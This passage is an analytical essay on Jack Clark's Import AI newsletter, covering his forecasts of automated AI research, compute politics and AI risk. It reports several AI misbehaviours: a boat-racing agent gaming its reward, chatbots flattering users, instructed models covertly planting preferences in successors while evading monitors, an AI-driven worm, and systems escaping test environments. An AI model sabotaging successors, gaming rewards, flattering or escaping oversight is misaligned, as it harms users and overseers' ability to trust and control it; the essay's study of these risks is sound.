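# Jack Clark's views on AI risk in the newsletter Import AI

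## What Import AI is and who writes it

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a former technology reporter, has written it since August 2016. In a typical issue, he summarizes recent research, comments on each item, and ends with a short piece of science fiction. Clark also co-founded Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and has a stake in the company. He therefore helps to shape the field he covers, but he writes the newsletter as a hobby, and Anthropic publishes its own positions elsewhere.

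### Clark's career

Clark first reported for The Register, a British technology news site, on subjects such as data centres, supercomputers and distributed systems (software that runs across many machines). According to the Chinese-language profile *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (凤凰网, 2026), Clark joined Bloomberg, the financial news company, in 2014 and gradually turned to AI there. Alistair Barr, an editor at Bloomberg, later recalled that few people paid attention to AI in 2015, but Clark kept asking to write about it. On the newsletter's About page, Clark claims, perhaps half in jest, to have been the world's only neural network reporter in those years. Almost all current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

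The first issue of Import AI came out on 1 August 2016. The next day, according to 凤凰网, Clark told a colleague that he had left Bloomberg and planned to spend a few months studying AI, because it mattered more than anything else. But in issue 4 of *Import AI*, on 22 August, Clark (2016) announced a job at OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, as its "Strategy and Communications Director". He wrote that the job was basically to explain AI to journalists, researchers, regulators and anyone else interested, and that he would keep up the newsletter in his spare time. He has been employed at an AI laboratory for nearly all of the newsletter's existence.

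Clark later became OpenAI's policy director, then co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and headed its policy work. He also helped found the AI Index, an annual Stanford report on AI progress, and served on the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024.

Clark's current titles date from March 2026, when Anthropic announced that he would become its Head of Public Benefit and lead a new internal body, the Anthropic Institute. The Institute brings together three research teams, which test the limits of what AI systems can do, study how people use them, and track their effects on jobs and the economy. It started with about 30 staff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Its task is to tell the public what Anthropic learns from information that only the builders of AI systems have. Anthropic also announced that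 Sarah Heck would lead its Public Policy team, which handles its positions on issues such as export controls and transparency. Since then, Clark's formal job has been closer to research and publication than to lobbying. He still held the public benefit title in September 2026, when *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reported on his interview with the American broadcaster NPR.

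### Readership and format

Published readership figures differ, mainly because they come from different years. ITIF's *Jack Clark* gives the lowest, more than 25,000 people. It is an undated biography from a Washington think tank and must have been written after Anthropic's founding in 2021. Clark reported 70,000 readers a week in a biography on the older Import AI website, which mentions jobs ending in 2024 and was still online in February 2026. Two biographies from 2026, ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark* and the Schwarzman Centre's *Unfinished Revolutions*, give more than 100,000 a week. All of these are round numbers from biographical notes, which speakers usually supply themselves, and nobody appears to have audited them. At face value, they imply that readership has grown about fourfold in five years or so.

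Clark published issue 476 of Import AI on 12 October 2026 and has averaged about nine issues every ten weeks since the newsletter began. Paying subscribers can comment and read some essays early.

The early issues were quite different from the present ones. Clark (2016), in *Import AI*, issue 1, gave most topics a sentence or two and a link, often with a joke. One entry praised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the control of superhuman AI, chiefly for inventing the phrase "Vingean Reflection". The early format included no regular commentary or fiction. Ten years later Clark, in *Import AI 458*, described a fixed routine in which he reads papers until he feels he understands them, summarizes each with a note on why it matters, and adds a short story that explores the implications.

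In *Import AI 480* (November 2026), for example, Clark reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture, open since 2008, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. He explains that an AI research system found the proof on the third day of a run and that Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, accepted it. He quotes the company and links to its announcement. Then, under the heading "Why this matters", he presents the result as a sign that the "singularity" has begun, by which he means a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them.

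Readers who use Import AI as evidence should treat the summary and the note separately. They can check the summary against the linked source, but the note is Clark's opinion, and an accurate summary is not evidence for that opinion. The two are not perfectly separate, because Clark also writes the headlines, which can include his judgements. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) introduced one new American model and one new European model as "worse-than-Chinese", and the scores beneath the headlines largely support this.

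Clark sometimes departs from the newsletter's usual format to publish longer essays. Some belong to an occasional series called "Import A-Idea", which he used in *Import AI 410* to discuss people who go into AI policy because they believe AI could end the world. He has also devoted all or most of some issues to speeches. Issue 458 reproduces a lecture at Oxford, and issue 477 reproduces an address in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund.

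The stories appear under the title "Tech Tales", usually with a list of the ideas behind them. In the story in issue 476, set in 2029, people can no longer talk safely to the most powerful AI systems, so they keep diaries for a year, train copies of themselves on the text and send the copies to talk instead. In the much sunnier story in issue 478, people design comic robot animals to cheer up children in hospital. Clark thinks that technologists badly underrate the arts as a way of thinking about what technology does, which may explain why he has kept publishing fiction alongside the research.

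Several terms recur in the newsletter. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Clark reports in issue 476 that the startup Reflection used 6,144 of Nvidia's data-centre chips for four weeks in the first stage of training a single model, and about 10,500 for another four weeks in the second. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Clark likens it to a 3D printer that could print a finer print head for itself. In October 2026 he moved his forecast for it from 2028 to 2027.

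### The stated purpose

On the About page, Clark writes that the greatest challenge of the century is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. By this he presumably means that people outside the laboratories should be able to follow it well enough to form a view of it. He believes that once we solve "information asymmetries", in which one party knows much more than another, "we will naturally build the infrastructures necessary to maintain stability".

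Clark argues that a small number of people know far more than everyone else about where AI is going, that explanation can narrow this gap, and that a society which understands the technology will build whatever it needs to stay stable. The first claim has good support, since Anthropic justifies its Institute by citing knowledge that only AI developers have. Import AI is an attempt to show that the gap can narrow. Its growing readership is some evidence that it can, although a large audience is weaker evidence than a well-informed one.

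Clark assumes the last step without arguing for it. He writes "naturally" where a reader would expect him to explain who builds the infrastructures, with what money and against whose opposition. People may understand a danger and still lack the power or the agreement to deal with it.

Clark's later writing gives reasons to doubt that better information alone would produce stability. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) told an audience in Bangkok that he had urged governments for ten years to build electricity and data-centre capacity for AI, and that few policymakers had listened. The message may never have really reached them, which would have left the information gap open, but AI companies already have the information. In issue 458, Clark describes developers in several countries as locked in a commercial and geopolitical competition that drowns out the gravest risks. If the best-informed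 parties cannot produce stability among themselves, a lack of information is at most part of the problem.

The public may not fit the theory either. In issue 475, Clark reports a poll of 2,498 Americans by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, in which 61 per cent thought it "not enough" for AI companies to agree to police themselves. Clark calls the gap between what voters want and what politicians do "inherently unstable". If he is right, a better-informed public could reduce stability unless institutions respond to it.

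A weaker version of the claim survives these objections. Governments and citizens can hardly respond well to a technology they do not understand, so information may be necessary for stability even if it is not sufficient. In practice, Clark arguably holds something like this view. In Bangkok he called for "unusual and serious rules" for AI and the companies building it, rather than relying on matters to take their natural course.

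### How Clark reads a low score

Issue 476 opens with a benchmark that is a useful example of how Clark interprets evidence, because he draws the opposite conclusion from the one the results seem to support. The startups Elorian and Scale AI built it to measure how well AI systems grasp what a scene implies but doesn't show. It has 522 questions about 288 images and 234 short video clips. They ask what happened just before the moment in the picture, what would fit in a space, what a person intends, or what rule a scene follows. People answered 93.1 per cent correctly. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model and the best of the AI systems, scored 53.6 per cent on a single attempt, and two Chinese models scored about half that.

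*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, emphasises that all 25 models tested score far below people. Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got two of the sample questions in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) wrong on all three attempts. One shows a library shelf with gaps and asks whether two more books would fit. The other shows horses pulling a plough and asks whether the chains bear its weight.

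Clark reports the gap fairly: he states in his headline that AI models lack intuitive visual reasoning, and he gives the human and machine scores side by side. But in the note he calls it "more interesting" that the models do as well as they do. He writes that many people have claimed true visual reasoning would require a world model, an internal representation of objects in space that a system can reason with. General-purpose language models, which weren't designed around such a representation, now get about half of the questions right, and Clark takes this as "something of a counter" to the claim. He names Claude alongside GPT, although he gives no score for Claude.

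There is a reasonable case for this reading of the result, because Clark has watched many low scores rise. In the first issue, Clark quoted a one-line puzzle about whether Joan or Susan had given help, and remarked that a computer would probably get it wrong. In issue 478, Clark returned to ProgramBench, a benchmark in which AI systems must rebuild whole programs from a finished copy and its documentation. Every model scored zero when it came out in May 2026, and within months Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 18.5 per cent. Someone who remembers this history will learn more from the kind of system that achieved a score on a new benchmark than from how high the score is.

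The inference about world models is weaker than the general attitude behind it. Some of the sample questions allow only two answers, so a system could get a fair number right by guessing, and Clark does not say what score guessing would earn. A score of about half also does not settle whether world models are necessary, because the systems may have answered the easier half from other clues and failed on the questions that needed a sense of space. The error analysis does not settle it either. The two most common mistakes were missing a decisive detail (21 per cent of failures) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20 per cent), which look more like failures of perception than of reasoning.

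Later evidence points towards the same weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark from late November, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single attempt, which fits Clark's emphasis on how much general models can do. But 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped far less than it did with text. The prompts test simple perception more than inference from a scene, so they are only indirect evidence on whether models need something like a world model.

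Clark takes some low scores at face value rather than as signs of strength. In issue 479 he covered Realtime-Bench, which tests AI systems on games and web tasks where a slow decision means failure. The best model passed 36 per cent of the tasks against a running clock, while models that reasoned at length passed 70 or even 80 per cent when the testers paused the clock. He treats the low scores as evidence that people cannot yet expect AI agents to perform well on such tasks.

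## Clark's arguments on compute, measurement and government capacity

Clark argues that AI systems become more capable, fairly predictably, as developers add compute and data, so whoever controls the chips holds political power. He thinks individual benchmarks have flaws but that many of them together show how fast the systems are improving. Much of what he asks of governments depends on this upward trend, and he argues that a government cannot govern AI unless it can measure this progress itself. He developed these claims in newsletter issues between 2020 and 2026 and in a paper he co-wrote in 2021.

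### Compute and political power

In *Import AI 431*, the text of a speech from October 2025, Clark explains how he came to believe that more compute produces more capable AI. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals at recognising photographs, mainly because its makers used more data and compute than anyone had before. AlphaGo, which defeated the best human player of the board game Go, had enough compute to practise for the equivalent of thousands of years. OpenAI's language models then gained abilities as the company made them larger. Clark calls himself "wired for skepticism" and says he accepted the idea after a decade of such results.

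Researchers have turned part of this experience into formulas called scaling laws. Each time developers multiply the compute used to train a language model by ten, its error in predicting text falls by a roughly constant proportion, so they can estimate the error before they build the model. Abilities are harder to forecast, and a developer may know how well the next model will predict text but not whether it will be able to repair a large program. Clark bases his expectations about abilities on the past record, which so far supports him.

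In *Import AI 181*, Clark (2020) defined "chiplomacy", a word he had first used the month before, as countries using diplomacy to compete for compute and other technology. He gave three examples. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open standard for designing chips, was moving from Delaware to Switzerland so that it could work with people from more countries. The United States was pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced chip-making equipment to China. A new trade deal put 25 per cent tariffs on some Chinese semiconductors.

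Clark compared this to the politics of oil. In the twentieth century, states used oil companies to seize resources abroad, and some of the companies grew strong enough to direct politics for their own ends, so the comparison is a warning about both. Elsewhere in the same issue, he asked whether it was right that only private firms were building the largest models, and whether governments could build some too.

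In issue 476, published in 2026, Clark described a project in which US government laboratories adapted a language model using about 1,700 chips in four supercomputers. He called it an important start but said its scale was roughly 100 times below the frontier. Days later he told an audience in Bangkok that most data-centre capacity was now in the United States, China and, increasingly, the Middle East. He expects laboratories and robots to become scarce next, because he thinks AI systems will soon propose more experiments than anyone can run.

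The strongest objection to chip controls is that they give the other side a reason to do without the restricted chips, while better software gets more out of the chips it has. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Sustaining Standards Leadership* that the RISC-V organisation grew from 236 members in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025, split among the United States, China and Europe. In *Import AI 482*, Clark covers a Chinese tool for testing how well AI systems can speed up software on Huawei's chips. He thinks it could help close the gap with the Western chips that export controls keep out of China. He covers similar cases in other recent issues. A single researcher at the startup Mirendil, working with AI, used less than $10 million of compute to build a model that outscored some well-known Chinese ones. Another startup, Core Automation, trained a model across two sites about 9,000 miles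 apart, which suggests that developers may not always need one giant data centre.

These examples are still small. Core Automation used 320 chips, whereas Clark says training a big model usually takes 10,000 to 100,000. Better software also helps the companies that already have the most chips. The evidence fits the narrower claim that a lead in compute helps a country stay ahead, and that withholding chips is more likely to delay a rival than to stop it. The comparison with oil is inexact here because a chip does more as software improves, while a barrel of oil yields about the same energy every year.

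### The evidence in issue 455

In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Clark estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that automated AI research will arrive by the end of 2028. By this he means that a leading AI system could train its own successor with no human involved. He put the chance for 2027 at 30 per cent. He also said that if it has not happened by the end of 2028, current methods probably have some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

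He based the forecast mainly on public results, including these:

| Measure | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix real problems in software projects | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes half the time | about 30 seconds (2022) | about 12 hours (2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | about 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
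| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 past machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's speed test | Make a small model's training code run faster | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

The time horizon grew about 1,400-fold in roughly four years, doubling every four to five months on average. On the speed test, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast.

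Clark concedes that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them. This reasoning is sound if each benchmark errs in its own way, because the errors partly cancel out. It is weaker if they all err in the same direction, and they may well do so, because nearly all of them consist of tasks with a clear goal and a result that a computer can score. AI companies can train their systems on that kind of task. Clark acknowledges that success is unusually easy to verify in one area, the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, but the same is true of most of the benchmarks in the table.

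The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity, that will change society over decades. They argue that benchmarks are a poor measure of usefulness at work, because the hard parts of most jobs are difficult to turn into a test. They expect even very capable systems to spread slowly, since people have to reorganise their work around them and institutions have to learn to trust them.

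Their argument weakens Clark's economic predictions more than his forecast about AI research. He expects a "machine economy" of companies with many computers and few employees, and such companies would face all the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. AI laboratories face far fewer delays because they build the tools themselves and can use them at once without anyone's permission. Clark accepts part of the point about delay. He cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest steps limit the speed of a whole process, and gives drug trials as an example.

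### From engineering to research

Amdahl's law applies to AI research too. If AI systems did four fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go five times as fast but would still need people. Clark's forecast requires AI to do the last fifth as well, and that part probably includes deciding what is worth trying.

Clark thinks AI systems could improve themselves without much originality, only more slowly. He argues that most progress in AI comes from making a working system larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and enlarging it again. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. Yet he also says he held the 2027 figure at 30 per cent because AI had not yet shown creativity "in a transformative and major way". The two positions are compatible only if originality affects when automated research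 arrives, not whether it does.

The evidence on both counts was modest when he wrote issue 455. PostTrainBench measures how well AI systems can train four small, unfinished language models to do better on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The best systems' versions scored 25 to 28 per cent, while the developers' own versions scored 51 per cent. On originality, mathematicians had tried a Google system on around 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they thought mildly interesting.

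Both kinds of evidence have since become stronger. In issue 481, Clark reports on FrontierML, which gives an AI system a small budget for data and compute on each of 21 machine-learning tasks. With $200 per task, a human researcher raised the average score by 66.1 points and Claude Opus 5.5 raised it by 58.8. Claude's gain was nearly nine tenths of the human's, which is much closer to human performance than the PostTrainBench result, which was half the human score. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the results do not form a trend.

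The mathematics has changed even more. Clark covered the quantum computing proof in issue 480, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The reason Clark gave in May no longer holds as he stated it.

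A narrower version of it survives. Clark had already warned that mathematics might be an exception, and there are reasons to think so. In both cases, the problem was already famous and a computer could check each step of an answer. AI researchers, however, must often decide which question to ask, and they may use weeks of compute to find out that an idea was poor.

TasteVal, the benchmark that led Clark to change his forecast, only partly fills this gap. It tests how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results in eight areas of AI development. Opus 5.5 did significantly better than a baseline drawn from 24 experts, at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. TasteVal defines research taste as including the choice of interesting problems, but it doesn't test that choice because it provides the problems.

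Clark gave no new percentage when he moved his forecast to 2027 in October. His figures from May imply a chance of about 30 per cent by the end of 2027 and another 30 per cent in 2028. If he still puts the total at 60 per cent, more than half of it must now fall by the end of 2027, so his figure for that period has risen above 30 per cent, though it is unclear how far. The two forecasts may also not refer to quite the same milestone, since he wrote of automated AI research in May and "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in October.

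The best outside evidence appeared a few weeks later. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that produces the time-horizon figures, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

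This supports Clark's claim that AI is greatly speeding up the people who build it. It has less bearing on creativity, because a laboratory could double its pace by automating engineering alone while people still chose the direction. Mirendil, whose whole business is automating AI research, wrote in the autumn that it did not think it had reached fully autonomous self-improvement. The proofs weaken Clark's reason for caution about 2027 more than METR's assessment does, and together they make a figure above 30 per cent reasonable. Neither shows an AI system running a research programme alone.

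Critics of issue 455 tend to accept its evidence on coding. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, a Substack essay that goes through Clark's claims one by one, calls the coding ability of language models well established. Its author still maintains that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable and might be impossible, but admits that this is at least as much a hope as a technical belief. The main disagreement is over whether skill at engineering will turn into skill at research, and coding scores, which make up much of Clark's case, cannot resolve it.

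### What governments can measure

If Clark is even roughly right about the pace, governments need to know about it while they can still act. His first contribution was the AI Index, which collects public data on the field, such as research papers and benchmark results. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) use the Index to show what simple counting can reveal, such as that computer vision accounted for 31.7 per cent of the AI papers posted to the main preprint server in 2020. They also explain that such indexes are not enough, because the institutions that run them usually lack a government's access to data and some may not last long.

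Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Clark therefore wanted governments to do the work themselves. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes. Their main example is face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found similar disparities. Whittlestone and Clark propose replacing occasional audits like these with continuous testing. They think outside contractors could help, but that governments should set the aims and keep the core data. They also suggest tracking who uses large amounts of compute, as an early warning of who is about to build a powerful system. Training spread across many sites, as at Core Automation, would make that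 warning less reliable.

The paper ends with three predictions of what will happen if governments do nothing. Companies will release harmful systems that governments have no tools to deal with. Surprised policymakers will pass hurried and badly informed laws. And private companies will fill the gap by funding measurement that suits their interests. The last prediction is awkward for Clark, who now leads the Anthropic Institute. Even if the Institute reports honestly, it is a private substitute for the public body he wanted.

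According to Clark, the United States has not built that body. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, discusses a strategy from the research organisation RAND that calls for visibility into compute and more regulatory expertise. He compares current US policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

Clark's demands on companies have grown since 2021. That year, he and Whittlestone said explicitly that they were not asking for privileged access to company information, and that governments could work with what an ordinary customer sees. In the October 2025 speech, Clark told the public to "force us" to share economic data, monitor the effects on mental health and child safety, and publish details about misaligned systems.

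Later events suggest that he was right to ask for more. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. No customer could have discovered this, and even METR could publish only part of what it saw. This was because Anthropic, which said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October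 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

The main objection to starting with transparency is that it takes too long. Shakeel Hashim made this objection in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an early 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed transparency rules first and binding rules later, once more evidence was available, while also predicting extremely powerful AI within a year or two. Hashim pointed out that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and that California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. He saw no reason to expect much stricter rules in less than a year.

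Hashim was writing about Amodei, but Clark's timetable has the same problem. SB 53 came 34 months after ChatGPT. When Clark published issue 455, the end of 2028 was about 32 months away and the end of 2027 about 20.

Amodei had already given one reply in his essay, that detailed laws written too early can become "safety theater" and are hard to undo. Clark gave a different one in his speech. He expects a crisis to give politicians cover for much bolder measures, and he wants information to be flowing beforehand so that they act on facts. That is a good reason to have transparency rules, but it depends on the crisis coming in time and being small enough to survive. Both men have since gone further. Clark said in Bangkok that AI research done by AI would probably need rules, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei published a five-part plan for legislation around the start of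 December.

Transparency and binding rules can be introduced together. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that restraint should come before any system can automate AI research, and treats mandatory reporting as the way to know when it is due. A law could set the trigger in advance to avoid a second long debate. But someone would have to measure whether the trigger had been met, and the paper warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Experts at a workshop mentioned by Transformer also found that existing benchmarks cannot accurately predict the course of automated AI research. METR had 11 weeks and far better access than any regulator is likely to get soon, yet its estimate still ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace.

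## What Clark fears, and how the tone changed after 2021

Clark wants governments to monitor AI partly because he thinks it could kill everyone. He worries that developers don't understand the systems they train, that those systems may pursue goals nobody intended, that AI may soon design its own successors, and that people will use AI to do harm. Some of these worries go back to 2016. He used to express them in short research summaries, often with a joke, but since 2025 he has also given speeches about "true creatures" and the singularity.

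### Systems that developers grow

Clark described his fears most fully in his October 2025 speech in Berkeley, California. He said that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made". Developers choose the data, the compute and the training method, but they don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, so they have to test a finished system to find out what it can do. He reported that Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes behaved as if it knew it was a tool. He compared this to a hammer coming off a production line and announcing that it is a hammer.

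After the speech, Clark and the audience discussed whether his argument depends on AI systems being conscious. He answered that consciousness is "not load-bearing at all". He is frightened because developers can neither fully explain nor predict what a system does, whether it talks about itself because it is imitating a person or because it is truly aware.

Clark sets consciousness aside, and he is right that most of his argument doesn't depend on it. But his description of AI as a "creature" that is "coming to life" is frightening partly because it suggests a mind. He also relies on the idea of consciousness when he says in the speech that AI is increasingly self-aware and will therefore "surely eventually" think about how it might want to be designed. A system could plan in this way without any inner experience, but then Clark would need evidence about how such systems plan to justify "surely",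 and he concedes that today's systems don't plan this way.

Clark worries about systems that pursue goals and that people don't understand. Ignorance is not dangerous in itself. For example, doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work.

### The boat that never finished the race

Clark's favourite example of a goal going wrong comes from a blog post he and Dario Amodei published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. The reward was the game's score. The program found a barrel worth many points in the middle of the course. It drove over the barrel, bounced off some walls, caught fire and came round to hit the barrel again, repeating this endlessly without ever finishing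 the race.

Clark sees no difference in principle between the boat and a language model that developers reward for seeming helpful. He mentions a friend with manic episodes who announces plans to sell everything and leave the state. Clark tells him to sleep on it, whereas a chatbot may tell him he is absolutely right.

In the same issue, Clark covers a Stanford and Carnegie Mellon study that supports the comparison. Eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. In disputes where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models said the user was not at fault 51 per cent of the time. People who had talked to a flattering model became less willing to repair the quarrel, but rated its answers more highly. Training a model on those ratings would reward flattery, much as the game's score rewarded the boat for going in circles.

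The study and the boat show that rewards often fail to capture what people want, but not that the result will be catastrophic. The boat's failure was obvious to anyone watching and harmed nobody, so the danger depends on how much power a system has and whether people notice the fault in time.

### Errors that build up over generations

People may find faults harder to notice once AI systems build other AI systems. In issue 455, where he gave his 60 per cent forecast for automated AI research, Clark warned that alignment methods that work today may fail on systems much smarter than their supervisors. He also gave a numerical example. Suppose a method is 99.9 per cent reliable each time one system builds the next. The chance that no generation has gone wrong is then:

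- after 50 generations, 0.999^50 = 95.1 per cent
- after 500 generations, 0.999^500 = 60.6 per cent (Clark prints 60.5)

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, and both assumptions greatly affect the result. If each new generation had a one-in-ten chance of correcting an earlier failure, the chance that the current system was sound would never fall below about 99 per cent. But if the failure rate doubled every ten generations because the systems were outgrowing the method, that chance would be about 73 per cent after 50 generations instead of 95. Five hundred generations would take more than 40 years at one a month, but about 16 months at one a day.

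Clark concludes that things can go wrong quickly unless the method is "100% accurate" and there are theoretical reasons to expect it to stay so. That is too strict, because a less reliable method is good enough if people can find and repair the failures. It matters more whether they can do this, and the early evidence is not reassuring. In issue 481, Clark covers a test in which Scale AI gave six leading models an ordinary job in training a successor, plus a secret task such as planting a hidden preference in it. The models completed the secret task in 36 per cent of 374 attempts, and the monitoring systems missed many of the attacks. The testers had told the models to do this, so the result shows that current models can sabotage a successor, but provides little evidence about whether they would try unprompted.

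### Misuse and speed

Clark has the most direct evidence for the danger that people will use AI to do harm. In issue 410, he reports on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about viruses. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. In issue 431, he describes researchers who used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer. The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed some of the designs, even after the researchers had helped to update it. In issue 467, from the summer of 2026, he covers a prototype computer worm that uses an AI model to break into machines and then runs copies of the model on them. The worm completed a full attack about 37 per cent of the time.

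These are still laboratory results. The protein researchers never made the proteins, and answering questions about viruses is easier than growing them. Clark's proposed defence is also uncomfortable, because he expects that someone will have to build and control the world's biggest AI model and use it to screen DNA orders.

Clark thinks speed may make all of this worse. In *Import AI 384* (2024), he summarised a paper that estimates human thought at about 10 bits (yes-or-no choices) of information per second and compares people in a world built for faster machines to snails crossing a highway. Clark called this difference in speed the best argument for AI risk, and the argument doesn't require the machines to be hostile.

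### Ten years of changing tone

In 2016 Clark treated such risks lightly. In the first issue he praised a nonprofit that studies superhuman AI, mainly for a funny phrase, and Amodei's reaction to the boat was "I love this boat". By early 2020, in issue 181, Clark was asking whether only private firms should build the largest models. His main concern in those years seems to have been politics. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, given while he was at OpenAI, he called AI a "political technology" and pointed to technology workers' protests over drones and face recognition.

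Anthropic's founding did not immediately change the newsletter. Later in 2021, Clark opened *Import AI 269* with a Chinese dialogue model. He attributed the claim that it was the world's largest of its kind to Baidu, its developer. Unsolved problems in AI safety came last of the three topics in the headline.

After ChatGPT brought AI to public attention, Clark became openly unsure. In *Import AI 337*, published in August 2023, Clark (2023) listed questions that confused him, such as whether a few companies or many should develop AI. He thought safety was a real problem and called existing alignment techniques "juvenile relative to the capabilities". But he noticed that people who were confident of disaster grew comfortable with authoritarian measures, even bombing data centres, and he kept wondering whether there were other ways to make AI safer. He admitted that his influence made him uneasy,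 and invited readers who were equally confused to have coffee with him.

Clark's doubts grew in 2024. In March, he described a new lobbying group against AI regulation as a "counterreaction to overreach on safety" (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 365*). In June, he looked back at GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019 for fear of misuse (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 375*). By 2024, anyone could train a similar model for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Clark compared himself to a trader who correctly predicts what will happen but gets the timing wrong.

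He drew a political lesson from this, writing in the extract reposted as *gpt2 five years on* that "policy is a ratchet", because governments rarely give back the powers they receive. He was therefore at odds with proposals to license AI developers or to temporarily halt AI development worldwide. The only idea from 2019 that he still held with confidence was that governments should monitor AI.

In March 2025 Clark said that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" that year, especially about how fast powerful AI was arriving (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*). A month later he mocked the calm language that AI companies use about risk. He imagined Ford admitting that its cars might decide to run over crowds and calling this "a long-term research challenge" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

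In issue 410, from 28 April 2025, Clark wrote that people who expect AI to end the world often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound". He imagines a minister who is already dealing with a war, inflation and terrorist plots when an earnest young expert says that "something akin to god" will arrive in two years. Every response has drawbacks. Export controls anger an industry, new institutions take staff from other work, and companies send far more people to negotiations than a government can. If the minister does all of this, the expert says that it has gained a little time.

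Six months later Clark told the Berkeley audience that he was "deeply afraid". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly attacked the speech. At Oxford in May 2026, Clark said that there were plausible scenarios in which AI could "kill every single person on the planet". He also predicted that people and an AI system would make a Nobel-winning discovery by April 2027. In October he told ministers and central bankers in Bangkok that "the singularity is here".

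Clark had come close to playing the earnest expert from issue 410, but he adapted the message to his listeners. He spent most of the Bangkok speech on growth, laboratories and infrastructure, and discussed the dangers fairly briefly. According to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese news report of the event, he also said that AI remained under human control for now, although some systems had recently escaped from test environments.

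### From 5 per cent growth to $44 trillion

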